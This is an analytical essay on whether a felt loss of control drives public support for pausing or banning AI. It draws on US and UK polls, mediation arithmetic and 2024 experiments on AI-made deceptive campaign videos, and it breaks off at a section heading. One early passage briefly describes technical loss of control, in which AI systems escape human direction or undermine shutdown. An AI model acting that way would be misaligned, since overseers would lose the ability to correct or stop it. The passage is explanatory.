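# Perceived Loss of Control and Public Demand to Stop or Slow AI

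## What a felt loss of control is, and how it could lead people to oppose AI

People encounter artificial intelligence (AI) through search engines, employers, hospitals and government offices, often without being asked first. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, 57% of US adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Majorities in American polls also think that AI is developing too fast, and many people support restriction, which here means any policy that slows, pauses or bans AI. A pause halts some AI development for a fixed time or until a condition is met, while a ban has no set end.

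The polls alone cannot establish that people want to stop AI because they feel they have lost control of it. Someone might favour a ban because they fear for their job or dislike the companies involved, and also happen to feel powerless.

### A belief about control, and a fact about machines

Perceived control is a person's belief that they can influence what happens to them. Psychologists have studied it under several names, including "locus of control", which is whether people think events depend on them or on outside forces, and "self-efficacy", which is the belief that one can affect one's surroundings. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* treats both as versions of the belief that one can steer events to gain rewards and avoid punishments. People can overestimate or underestimate their control. For example, a man who has switched off every AI feature on his phone may feel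 in control even though his bank uses software to score his loan application.

A perceived loss of control is people's feeling that they, or the public, no longer control decisions that matter to their lives or country. It often overlaps with two political beliefs, though it need not concern politics. Political efficacy is the belief that one can understand and affect politics, and that government responds. Collective agency is the belief that a group, such as a town or a nation, can set goals together and reach them. A person can hold one belief without the other. For example, a woman who is sure that her senator ignores her letters may still believe that her town can keep out a data centre if its residents vote together. Stollberg, Fritsche and Jonas (2024) write in *To change, but not to preserve!* that people judge whether a group has collective agency by whether it has a goal of its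 own, visibly acts on it, and gets results.

AI researchers use "loss of control" in a different sense, which can be called technical loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Experts disagree about how likely this is. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Technical loss of control could happen without the public noticing. Avoiding it would not guarantee the public any control, because an AI system that obeys its owner perfectly may leave everyone else with no say.

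A felt loss of control can overlap with an actual one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control to AI as loss of control, alongside cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. A country that handed one decision after another to AI might lose control this way, and its citizens might sense it happening. But their survey answers can't show how much control the country has handed over.

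### How surveys measure the feeling

The most direct questions ask people about control in their own lives. Pew Research Center (2025) asks how much control people think they have "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life", with answers from "a great deal" to "none". A second question asks them to choose between being comfortable with the amount of control they have and "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life". The two questions measure different things, since a person can have little control and be content with it. Neither measures a loss in the strict sense, because neither asks whether the person used to have more control.

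Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025) found that few AI experts or members of the public think they have much control over AI in their own lives, so reporting little control is not a sign of ignorance about AI.

Other researchers ask people whether they agree or disagree with a statement. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) used two statements, one of which reads: "As AI increasingly takes over decision-making, we risk losing control over our lives." They call the result personal loss of control, though the statement is about "we" and names AI as the cause. A person could agree with it as a general opinion about technology while feeling in control of their own life.

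Survey questions about loss of control at the political level need not mention AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a British experiment that asked people whether they agreed that "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". This wording is useful because agreeing with it is not in itself a complaint about AI, but people who agreed may have had banks, the EU or their own government in mind.

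In *The bright side of pessimism*, a psychological experiment on wealth redistribution, some Italian participants rated the statement "I can do a lot to change important aspects of my life", and others rated the same statement with "Italy" in place of "my life". This substitution changes what the statement measures, but the second version is still about what the individual respondent can do for the country. It is closer to a measure of political efficacy than of collective agency, which would require asking what Italians can do together.

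Other survey questions are about humanity as a whole. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans whether, once AI systems are advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". Someone can agree with this forecast of technical loss of control without feeling personally powerless today, so wide agreement in a poll shows belief in a risk rather than felt powerlessness. Their index of lost human control also included a much milder statement, that AI systems can influence people's opinions and decisions, which even an AI enthusiast might agree with.

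Statements of this kind are prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. This inflates the share of people who appear to feel a loss of control. A bigger problem arises if the same survey also asks people to agree that AI should be stopped. People who habitually agree will tend to agree with both statements, which makes the two opinions look more closely linked than they are.

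Survey results also depend on who answers. A probability panel such as Pew's recruits members by randomly sampling residential addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection. An opt-in panel such as Prolific, which supplied the participants for most experiments on this subject, consists of people who signed up to take paid surveys. Researchers often pick a sample from it that matches the population on traits such as age and sex. Hou and colleagues caution that Prolific participants typically differ from the population in age and education. This is a serious problem for estimating what share of the public wants a ban, but a smaller one for comparing two randomly formed groups from the same panel, although volunteers could react to a text differently from other people.

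### Four routes to restriction, and one away from it

Suppose the feeling is real and widespread. Why would it make anyone want to restrict AI?

The simplest explanation is that people who feel they have lost control want to stop AI to get it back. Psychologists call this motive reactance. When people perceive a threat to a freedom, they want to restore it, especially if they value it highly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described political campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants judged contact by an AI chatbot as more threatening to their autonomy, and less acceptable, than contact by a human campaigner. But the researchers attribute this mainly to a sense that machines are the wrong agents for political persuasion. They use reactance to explain a separate effect, that of openly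 trying to change someone's mind. They also didn't ask participants about restricting AI. If people want to restore their own control, a national halt is an indirect way to do it. A working opt-out should satisfy many of them, unless they have concluded that opting out is impossible.

People may instead take a loss of control as a sign of danger. A passenger can be frightened by a drive that the driver finds ordinary, and people may likewise be more alarmed by a technology that nobody seems to control than by one that a known party controls. If so, being able to opt out would change little, because the danger would remain for everyone. Pew Research Center asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. Of these, 17% mentioned concerns about human control, split almost evenly between AI taking over and nobody having control over it, while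 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections. This suggests that control is a minority concern even among worried people, but the larger category includes people who fear becoming too dependent on AI, which is arguably also a loss of control.

People's sense of danger from AI can also change separately from their sense of control over it. Hou and colleagues gave 97 people a set of articles on catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. The result on loss of human control was inconclusive, perhaps partly because the questions before and after the reading differed.

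Group-based control theory holds that people whose personal control is threatened seek control through groups that are able to act. Stollberg and colleagues review experiments in which reminders of helplessness made people follow their group's norms more closely. A nation that halted AI would show a common goal, visible action and a clear effect, but so would a nation that set out to build the most powerful AI before its rivals. The theory alone therefore does not predict whether people whose control is threatened will favour restriction or nationalist AI policy, meaning policy that favours domestic AI, excludes foreign AI or puts national advantage first. Much depends on which project they think their group has adopted.

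Finally, people who distrust regulators may prefer a simple ban. A licensing agency has to weigh evidence, grant exceptions and resist lobbying, all out of public view. A ban on building a certain kind of system leaves less room for quiet concessions. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers on EU rules, found that people's judgement of whether current regulation is adequate was among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements. Trust and perceived risk also mattered. The study is observational, and supporting legal requirements is very different from wanting a ban. Distrust could also weaken support for a ban, since people who think the government is captured or incompetent have little reason to expect it to enforce one.

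Powerlessness can just as easily produce resignation. People who feel that nothing they do matters may see no point in signing a petition, voting or even forming a view about AI policy. According to Stollberg and colleagues, when efforts to regain control seem futile, people may look for order elsewhere, for instance in existing hierarchies, God or a strong government. Such people might accept whatever the authorities decide about AI, including a decision to speed it up. Resignation would be hard to detect in a poll, because a resigned person can tell an interviewer that AI should stop and then do nothing about it. It could also hide the other routes, because if powerlessness leads some people to support restrictions and makes others apathetic, the average relationship between powerlessness and support for restrictions may be close to zero even though the feeling strongly affects both groups.

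### Why experiments leave the central link open

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents different texts, which lets them attribute differences in answers to the texts. Jungherr and colleagues randomly assigned descriptions of how election campaigns use AI, then measured both felt loss of control and support for stopping AI. If a text raises both, that does not show that the felt loss of control caused the support for stopping AI.

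Call the text X, felt loss of control M, and support for a ban Y. The supposed chain runs from X to M to Y, and two equations describe it:

M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

Here *a* is how much the text raises felt loss of control, and *b* is how much one more point of felt loss raises support for a ban. The term *c′* covers everything the text does to support by other paths, such as making people angry. The *i* terms are baselines, and the *e* terms stand for all the other influences on a person's answers. Putting the first equation into the second gives the total effect of the text on support:

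c = c′ + a × b

The product *a* × *b* is the indirect effect, the part of the text's effect that runs through felt control, and it is the quantity in dispute. Participants were randomly assigned to read the text or not, so the two groups were alike on average beforehand. The difference between them in M is therefore a fair estimate of *a*, and the difference in Y is a fair estimate of *c*. But people who feel a greater loss of control were not randomly assigned to feel that way. They differ from other people in many ways, any of which might explain why they also want a ban.

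The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand people read a text about AI and a thousand do not. On a seven-point scale, felt loss of control averages 4.5 among the readers and 4.0 among the rest, so *a* is 0.5. Support for a ban is 39% among the readers and 30% among the rest, so *c* is 9 percentage points. Within each group, support is 6 percentage points higher for each extra scale point of felt loss of control. If that slope were causal, the indirect effect would be 0.5 × 6 = 3 percentage points, a third of the total effect.

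Suppose people who distrust technology companies tend to feel powerless and also to favour bans. Among people with equal distrust, the slope might then be only 2, or zero. If feeling powerless makes people resigned, the slope might even be negative.

| True value of b (invented) | Indirect effect, a × b | Effect by other paths, c′ | Total effect, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
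| 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| −2 | −1 | 10 | 9 |

Every row fits the randomised comparison equally well. In the last row, the text raises support for a ban despite making people feel powerless.

The link between felt loss of control and support for a ban could have explanations other than distrust. People who already want a ban may feel powerless because nobody has enacted one. The text may also raise fear along with felt loss of control, in which case researchers would attribute fear's effect to felt loss of control. Measuring distrust or fear and comparing people with similar levels helps, but it only accounts for the influences researchers thought to measure.

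Multiplying the average *a* by the average *b* can also give the wrong indirect effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the text raises felt loss of control by one point in half the population, but the feeling doesn't affect their support for a ban. In the other half, the text doesn't change the feeling, but each additional point of it would raise support by 12 points. The average *a* (the text's effect on the feeling) is 0.5 and the average *b* (the feeling's effect on support) is 6, which gives an indirect effect of 3 points. The true indirect effect is zero, because the text doesn't change anyone's support by changing the feeling.

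The obvious remedy is to randomise the feeling of control, which psychologists often try to do by asking some participants to recall a time when they lacked control and others a time when they had it. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* examined this method, first in memories written by more than a thousand participants and then in an experiment with 506 people. Besides differing in control, the low-control and high-control memories differed in how emotional they were and in what part of life they concerned. If people reminded of helplessness then support a ban more strongly, the reason might be low mood rather than a felt lack of control. Such experiments therefore narrow the range of plausible values for *b* but don't establish its exact value.

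### Why the cause matters for legitimacy

Whether or not a government restricts AI, it needs legitimacy as well as favourable polls. Legitimacy means that people accept an authority's right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. Political scientists usually trace it to three sources. Input legitimacy depends on who takes part, for example through elections or public hearings. Throughput legitimacy depends on how decisions are made, including whether the process is open and whether people can challenge the outcome. Output legitimacy depends on results.

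Wuttke and colleagues regard both trust and perceived control as foundations of democratic legitimacy, but one can rise without the other. A government could regulate AI so well that accidents became rare, and get credit for that, while citizens still felt that experts and companies had decided everything without them. A good safety record should calm people who want restrictions because they fear danger, but it may not calm people who object to having had no say. Those people could also object to a pause that officials imposed without consulting anyone.

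## American polls on control over AI and the pace of its development

The main American figures on how much control people feel they have over AI come from the Pew survey of 5,023 adults that Kennedy and colleagues reported, which ran from 9 to 15 June 2025. In it, 57% thought they had little or no control over whether AI plays a part in their lives, 30% thought they had some, and 13% thought they had a great deal or quite a bit. When asked about control over how AI enters their lives, 61% wanted more, 17% were comfortable with what they had, and 21% were unsure.

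McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, had asked 5,410 adults the second question in August 2024, when 55% wanted more control. The rise to 61% is more than sampling error would normally produce in samples this large. A fall in "not sure" answers, from 26% to 21%, matched most of the rise, while the comfortable share fell only from 19% to 17%. This may be because undecided people formed a view, rather than because comfortable people became dissatisfied.

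These figures are now almost eighteen months old, and people use AI more now. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in the summer of 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. Using AI more could make people feel more in control, since they choose what to ask a chatbot and when. It could also make them feel less in control if they have to use it. In Rutgers' summer 2026 survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 31% of employed adults said that their job requires them to use AI.

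Many people evidently want more control over AI without wanting less of it. In the June 2025 survey, 73% were willing to let AI help at least a little with their daily tasks. The pattern is even clearer among AI experts. McClain and colleagues also surveyed 1,013 people who had written or presented work at AI conferences, and 57% of them wanted more control over AI in their lives, about the same share as among the public. Yet 47% of these experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. The expert figures describe only those who chose to respond.

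Some of the demand may be for little more than information, which a disclosure law could provide without slowing AI development. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell AI-made pictures, videos and text from human work, and 53% had little or no confidence that they could. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said employers should disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or job applicants.

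### How fast is too fast

At least six American polls in 2026 asked about the pace of AI. Pew asked whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, in a poll reported by Gottfried and colleagues. In early May, the polling firm YouGov (2026), working with *The Economist*, asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and added "don't know" as an answer. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the September results of AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which asked about AI technology in the United States.

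| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered |
| Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 25% | 8% | about 3% |

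The 71% is probably high because YouGov gave people no way to say they were unsure. When YouGov later offered "don't know" as an option, 12% chose it. The share answering "too fast" fell by six points, "right pace" by five and "too slowly" by one. The simplest explanation is that about half of unsure people pick "too fast" when they have to choose. If half of Pew's unsure 16% had done the same, Pew's figure would also have been 71%. This estimate is rough because each YouGov poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so a six-point gap between them is barely more than chance could produce, and the wording of the question also changed.

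Only 64% in the AP-NORC poll said "too fast", even though nearly everyone gave one of the three main answers, which should have raised that share. The missing "not sure" option therefore doesn't explain the result. More people said "too slowly" than in the Pew or YouGov polls, perhaps because the mention of the United States made some of them think of competition with China, though this is a guess. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar results from a January Fox News poll, with 59% saying too quickly, 33% the right pace and 6% too slowly. These differences don't show a trend, because no pollster here asked the same question in the same way twice.

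The gap between the parties varies much more across polls than the overall share does. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov (2026) had found 77% and 68% in early May, and 71% and 66% at the end of the month. Estimates for one party rest on fewer people and so vary more, but a jump from 5 points to 22 is hard to explain by that alone. It could reflect the approaching midterm elections or just the different question.

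People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to do anything about it. Other polls have asked whether people would back a pause or a ban. AP-NORC asked what the government should prioritise, and about eight in ten people, with similar shares in both parties, rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. But Democrats and Republicans also gave similar priority to promoting technological innovation. People rated each goal separately, so nobody had to say which should come first if the two conflict.

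People can also interpret "human control" in different ways. Some will have thought of technical loss of control, while others may have thought of whether a person or an AI decides on a loan. The Rutgers researchers found that fewer than one in ten adults would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. Many of the same people would let it help, and 34% would allow AI to assist with hiring if a person made the final decision. Someone with this view wants humans in control but might be happy for AI development to continue at full speed.

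British opinion on the pace of AI development is close to American opinion. In UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI*, a December 2025 survey with an effective sample of 2,774 adults, 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. In one of the study's focus groups, a former teacher in Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Her remark expresses a perceived loss of control, although she may have been talking about who gets the money as much as who makes the decisions. In the survey, 68% expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations, and 57% worried about its effect on personal freedom. Since Britain has different parties and a different government, American party politics can't be the whole reason people think AI is developing too fast. However, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*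 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of 24 other countries than in the United States.

### Whether opinion has moved

Pew's longest-running AI question is whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The latest figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points.

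In Gallup's polling for Bentley University, the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The latest rise returned the share to about its 2023 level, so it looks like a sharp turn against AI only if the 2023 poll is left out. Pew found no similar softening of opinion in between, perhaps because it asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks about harm.

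Pew and Gallup both offer a middle answer, which 37% chose in Pew's latest survey and 52% in Gallup's. Only 9% chose the positive answer in each survey. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that offering a middle answer considerably changes the share of people who give positive or negative answers, but negative answers are more common either way.

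Young adults have become more negative about AI. In Gallup's polling, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, while the share of all adults was nearly the same in both years, at 40% and 39%. Young adults use AI the most, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their negative views.

People have also become angrier about AI. Rutgers researchers found that 30% of adults described themselves as angry about it in summer 2026 (n = 5,154), up from 19% in late 2024 (n = 4,767). The 2026 sample was opt-in and online, so the exact level is somewhat uncertain, but the change is more reliable if the sample leaned the same way both times. Half of adults said they were worried, as did 48% of those who use AI every day. Pew's measure of concern moved by one point over roughly the same period. The number of Americans with misgivings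 therefore seems to have stayed about the same, while more of them have become angry.

This anger matters because it could lead people to support restrictions whether or not they feel powerless. A rise in anger could reflect a growing sense of lost control, since people get angry when others make decisions for them, but it could also come from other causes, such as layoffs, electricity bills and fake videos.

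Party loyalty can shift opinion even when people's own dealings with AI haven't changed. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By summer 2026, after Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence barely changed at 46%. Much of this swing probably reflects who was in power, since it seems unlikely that Democrats lost control over AI in their own lives just as Republicans gained it. The parties remain close on regulation, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting AI strictly regulated.

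### How much people care

Asking people about AI makes them think about it, which they may not do otherwise. In September 2026 a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed in his unsuccessful run for Congress in New York, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of the 13 issues voters said they cared about. An organisation that campaigns on AI would presumably have preferred a higher ranking, so the sponsor's interest is no reason to doubt this one. About half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast, a smaller share than in the other polls.

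A low ranking means a politician can, for now, ignore the majority on AI without losing many votes. But lists of issues may understate how much AI matters to people. Someone who has lost work to a chatbot may tell a pollster that they care about jobs. UK Compass makes this point about Britain, where people encounter AI in pricing, hiring and credit scoring without necessarily calling it AI. The same research found that Britons who favour regulation are more politically active, and more likely to vote, than those who do not. This suggests that the demand for rules does not come mainly from people too resigned to act on it, although a general interest in politics could also explain the finding.

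In the Bores poll, voters of both parties also agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Of all the questions in these polls, this one comes closest to measuring a wish for collective control. The comparison is lopsided, though, because few people would side with billionaires over the public on any subject. The question also doesn't measure what the public would decide, which could be faster development.

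### Whether the same people hold both opinions

Pew's 57% who say they have little or no control and the 63% who think AI is moving too fast come from different surveys, eight months apart, so they don't show whether the first group makes up most of the second. Even if both figures came from one survey, they would be compatible with almost any relationship between the two opinions. The share of adults holding both could be anywhere from 20%, the minimum because 57 and 63 add up to 120, to 57%. The table shows what each extreme would mean, along with the case where the two opinions are unrelated.

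| Adults who hold both opinions | "Too fast" among the 57% with little or no control | "Too fast" among the other 43% |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (the most possible) | 100% | 14% |
| 36% (no relationship) | 63% | 63% |
| 20% (the fewest possible) | 35% | 100% |

In the bottom row, people who feel powerless are much less likely than others to think AI is moving too fast, yet the national percentages are the same in every row. To find out which row is right, a pollster has to cross-tabulate, or report the answers to one question separately for each answer to another. YouGov did this in May for two other opinions. Of the people who thought it likely that everyone would gain economically from AI, 55% were optimistic about its long-term impact, while 69% of those who thought it unlikely were pessimistic. The appendix to Pew's report on its June 2025 survey breaks the control questions down by sex, race,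 age, education and party, but not by support for restricting AI.

Those breakdowns allow a cruder test of whether the groups that feel least in control are also the most wary. Similar shares of Republicans (58%) and Democrats (56%) said they had little or no control, so this feeling cannot easily explain a 22-point gap between the parties on pace, unless it has changed a great deal since 2025 or leads Democrats and Republicans to different conclusions. Men and women were equally likely to say they had little or no control (57%), yet 55% of women and 45% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. By education, the relationship was reversed. People with postgraduate degrees were more likely than those with a high-school education or less to want more control (69% to 51%), but less likely to be mainly concerned (43% to 54%).

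Differences by age fit better with a link between feeling little control and thinking AI is developing too fast. Among people aged 65 and over, 74% felt they had little or no control, compared with 42% of those under 30. In YouGov's early May poll, the older group was also more likely to say AI was developing too fast, by 79% to 64%. But Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Differences between groups also may not hold for individuals. Older people might think AI is developing too fast because they use it less, and within every age group, people who feel they have little control might be no more likely than others to want it slowed down.

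The questions also differ in that Pew asked about control over one's own life, whereas a question about pace asks for a judgement about the world, and people tend to be more hopeful about themselves. YouGov (2026) found in late May that 37% expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 35% for the worse, but only 17% expected it to affect the economy for the better and 41% for the worse. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a pollster's essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports a similarly even split among voters, with 42% expecting AI to be more helpful and 39% more harmful. Someone who feels entirely in control of their own use of AI may still want it slowed down for the sake of their children or colleagues.

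Many Americans also feel a loss of control beyond AI. In the early May poll in which 71% said AI was moving too fast, 67% said that things in the country were "out of control" and 18% said they were under control. If people who feel this way also say they have no control over AI, their answer may reflect their view of the country more than their view of the technology. To test properly whether a sense of lost control is linked to support for restricting AI, researchers would have to ask the same people about control over AI, control in general and a specific restriction, and the results would still show only a correlation.

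## The election experiments: learning of AI deception raises support for a ban

In 2024, Jungherr and colleagues went further than the polls. They randomly varied what Americans read about AI in election campaigns, then measured both felt loss of control and support for stopping AI in the same people. They ran three studies and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans beforehand, so they could not choose an analysis based on its results.

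### What people dislike about AI in campaigns

In April 2024, 1,199 members of an online panel rated a random selection from fifteen campaign uses of AI. Five were deceptive, such as robocalls that use software to impersonate the candidate. Five were ways of reaching voters, such as ads adapted to each person, and five were mostly internal work, such as transcribing meetings. People disliked nearly all of them. Fake social media posts from invented supporters worried 76%, but even transcription worried 54%, and 53% thought it was not how campaigns should act. Only planning routes for door-to-door canvassers fell just below half on both questions. Much of the objection is therefore to the use of AI in politics itself, and deception adds to it.

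The researchers also asked people to describe the risks in their own words, then used a language model to sort the answers. People mentioned deception far more often than lost agency, meaning voters losing the ability to choose for themselves. They mentioned lost agency more often in response to targeted outreach than to deception. This is some evidence against the idea that deception alarms people by making them feel powerless. However, the sorting rules counted a fear of being lied to as deception rather than lost agency, so some answers may have been about both.

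### What changed when people read about deception

In June 2024, the researchers recruited 1,985 people through Prolific for an experiment. A quarter of them read that candidates of all parties use AI to make videos in which their opponents appear to say controversial things or behave badly, and that these videos are "pure fiction". Another quarter read about campaign operations, such as using AI to write emails, speeches and policy documents. A third group, also a quarter, read about outreach, in which AI analyses consumer data and voting histories to send each voter a personal message, and the rest read nothing.

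The researchers then asked whether developing, training and using powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". They modelled the wording on a widely discussed public call to halt AI. The question gives no end date or condition for lifting the halt, so it is closer to a ban than a pause, though some people may have read "for the time being" as temporary. It also covers the use of AI, so people who took it literally and agreed may have been supporting a shutdown of existing chatbots.

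Of the people who had read nothing, 29% agreed, compared with 38% of those who had read about deception. The margin of error on this nine-point gap is about six points. Acquiescence bias may have inflated both percentages, but it should have affected the two groups about equally, so it doesn't explain the gap. The deception text raised support by seven points compared with the outreach text. Support was also six points higher than with the operations text, but that difference was not statistically significant.

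Nine points may be an overestimate. The same people also rated three statements about regulating AI in general, one of which was almost identical to the ban question. Their average rating rose by only 0.20 on a seven-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance (Jungherr et al., appendix).

Reading about AI deception raised felt loss of control by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale compared with reading nothing, a small standardised effect of about 0.17. The difference was 0.20 compared with reading the outreach text, just short of significance, and 0.11 compared with reading the operations text, well within what chance could produce. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that reading about deception made people feel less in control than reading about AI-written emails did.

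The scale averages agreement with two statements. The first is that "we" risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decision-making. The second is "As AI increasingly takes over communication, it becomes harder to make well-informed decisions." A person who has just read about fake videos could agree more strongly with the second statement because fake videos make it harder to know what is true. The researchers report only the effect on the average, so some or all of the increase might reflect worry about being misinformed.

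### Whether felt loss of control explains support for a ban

The deception text may have raised felt loss of control and support for a ban separately. Jungherr and colleagues neither preregistered nor reported a mediation test, which would estimate how much of the effect on support was due to the change in felt control.

Their figures limit how much of the rise in ban support felt control could explain. The text changed felt control by 0.28 points, so by the formula for an indirect effect given earlier, each extra point of felt loss would have to raise support by about 32 percentage points to explain the full nine-point rise. But the scale has six steps from bottom to top, and support can't rise by more than 100 percentage points over all of them, or about 17 per step if every step counts equally. At that maximum, felt control would account for just under five of the nine percentage points.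 The true share could be zero, or it could be higher than this if the text's effect on felt control was larger than measured, or if support rises most steeply in the middle of the scale, where many people are.

The researchers emphasise perceived norm violation, the judgement that someone has broken the rules of acceptable conduct. They suggest that people think deceptive videos violate the norms of campaigning, and then treat the videos as typical of what AI does. A person could therefore support a ban out of disapproval, without feeling any less in control of their own life.

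To measure this, the researchers asked people whether they agreed that "Using AI is not how political campaigns should act." The deception text raised agreement by 0.65 points, a standardised effect of about 0.35, twice the effect on felt control. That seems to favour the norm-violation explanation, though the results for the other two texts complicate it. The table gives each group's average, adjusted for small differences in gender and education.

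| | No text | Outreach text | Operations text | Deception text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use violates campaign norms (1–7) | 5.17 | 4.20 | 4.41 | 5.82 |
| Stricter oversight of AI in elections (1–7) | 4.90 | 4.37 | 4.39 | 5.51 |
| Felt loss of control (1–7) | 4.35 | 4.43 | 4.52 | 4.63 |
| Stop powerful AI (agree) | 29% | 31% | 32% | 38% |

People who read about outreach or operations saw AI in campaigns as much less of a norm violation than people who read nothing, presumably because they had expected something worse. They also wanted less oversight of AI in elections, but they were no less likely to support a ban on AI. If support for a ban changed with perceived norm violation at the rate implied by the effects of the deception text, only about 16% of the outreach group would have supported one, but 31% did.

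Norm violation therefore explains opinions about election rules well but opinions about a general ban poorly. It could still explain opinions about the ban if the outreach group were judging personalised messages when they answered the norm question but still thinking of fake videos when they answered the ban question. The norm question would then not have measured what they disapproved of.

Felt loss of control fits the pattern better, since the four groups rank in the same order on felt loss of control as on support for a ban. This is weak evidence, though. The deception group is highest on both measures, but the differences among the other three groups are small enough to be chance, and those three would fall in the same order by luck one time in six.

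The data are public, so other researchers could check whether the participants who felt the greatest loss of control were also the most likely to support a ban, though this would show only a correlation.

### Blaming one party

Later in June 2024, the researchers recruited 4,451 more people through Prolific, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read that Republican candidates were using AI to make fake videos of their opponents, some read the same about Democratic candidates, and some read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 28% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 39% of Republicans supported stopping AI.

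| Readers | Party blamed | Rise in perceived norm violation (1–7 scale) | Change in support for stopping AI (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.84 | +12 | 6 to 18 |
| Democrats | Democrats | 0.56 | +7 | 1 to 12 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.62 | +4 | −1 to 10 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.50 | +3 | −3 to 9 |
| Republicans | Republicans | 0.23 | 0 | −6 to 6 |
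| Republicans | Democrats | 0.54 | +5 | −1 to 11 |

Support for a ban clearly rose only among Democrats. Among those who read about Republican deception, it reached 40%, about the same as Republicans' support without reading anything. But the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the five-point rise among Republicans who read about Democratic deception is not reliably smaller than the seven-point rise among Democrats who read the same text. The average change across all six rows is about five points, so the nine-point rise in the earlier experiment may be at the high end of the effect such a text can have.

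These results fit the norm-violation explanation better. Support for a ban rose most where perceived norm violation rose most, and didn't rise at all where it rose least. But general worry about AI in campaigns followed much the same pattern, so the researchers can't tell whether disapproval or fear raised support. They also didn't measure felt loss of control this time, so the larger experiment can't support or rule out that explanation.

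Party loyalty affected how people reacted. Republicans who read about Republican deception became no more worried about AI in campaigns. When asked whether AI regulation should focus on safety or innovation, they moved 0.27 points towards innovation on a seven-point scale. In the appendix, the researchers count this as support for the prediction that they would prioritise safety, but on the scale as they describe it, the change is in the opposite direction. If people were simply reacting to a feeling that humans were losing control of AI, it should matter less which party had used it.

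Neither party became less popular with any group after its candidates were accused of deception. Oddly, the only rating that changed significantly was that of the Democratic Party among Republicans who read about Republican deception, and it fell slightly. For every other rating, the researchers tested for and ruled out a meaningful change, which they defined as about a fifth of a standard deviation or more.

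### Threatened freedom and campaign chatbots

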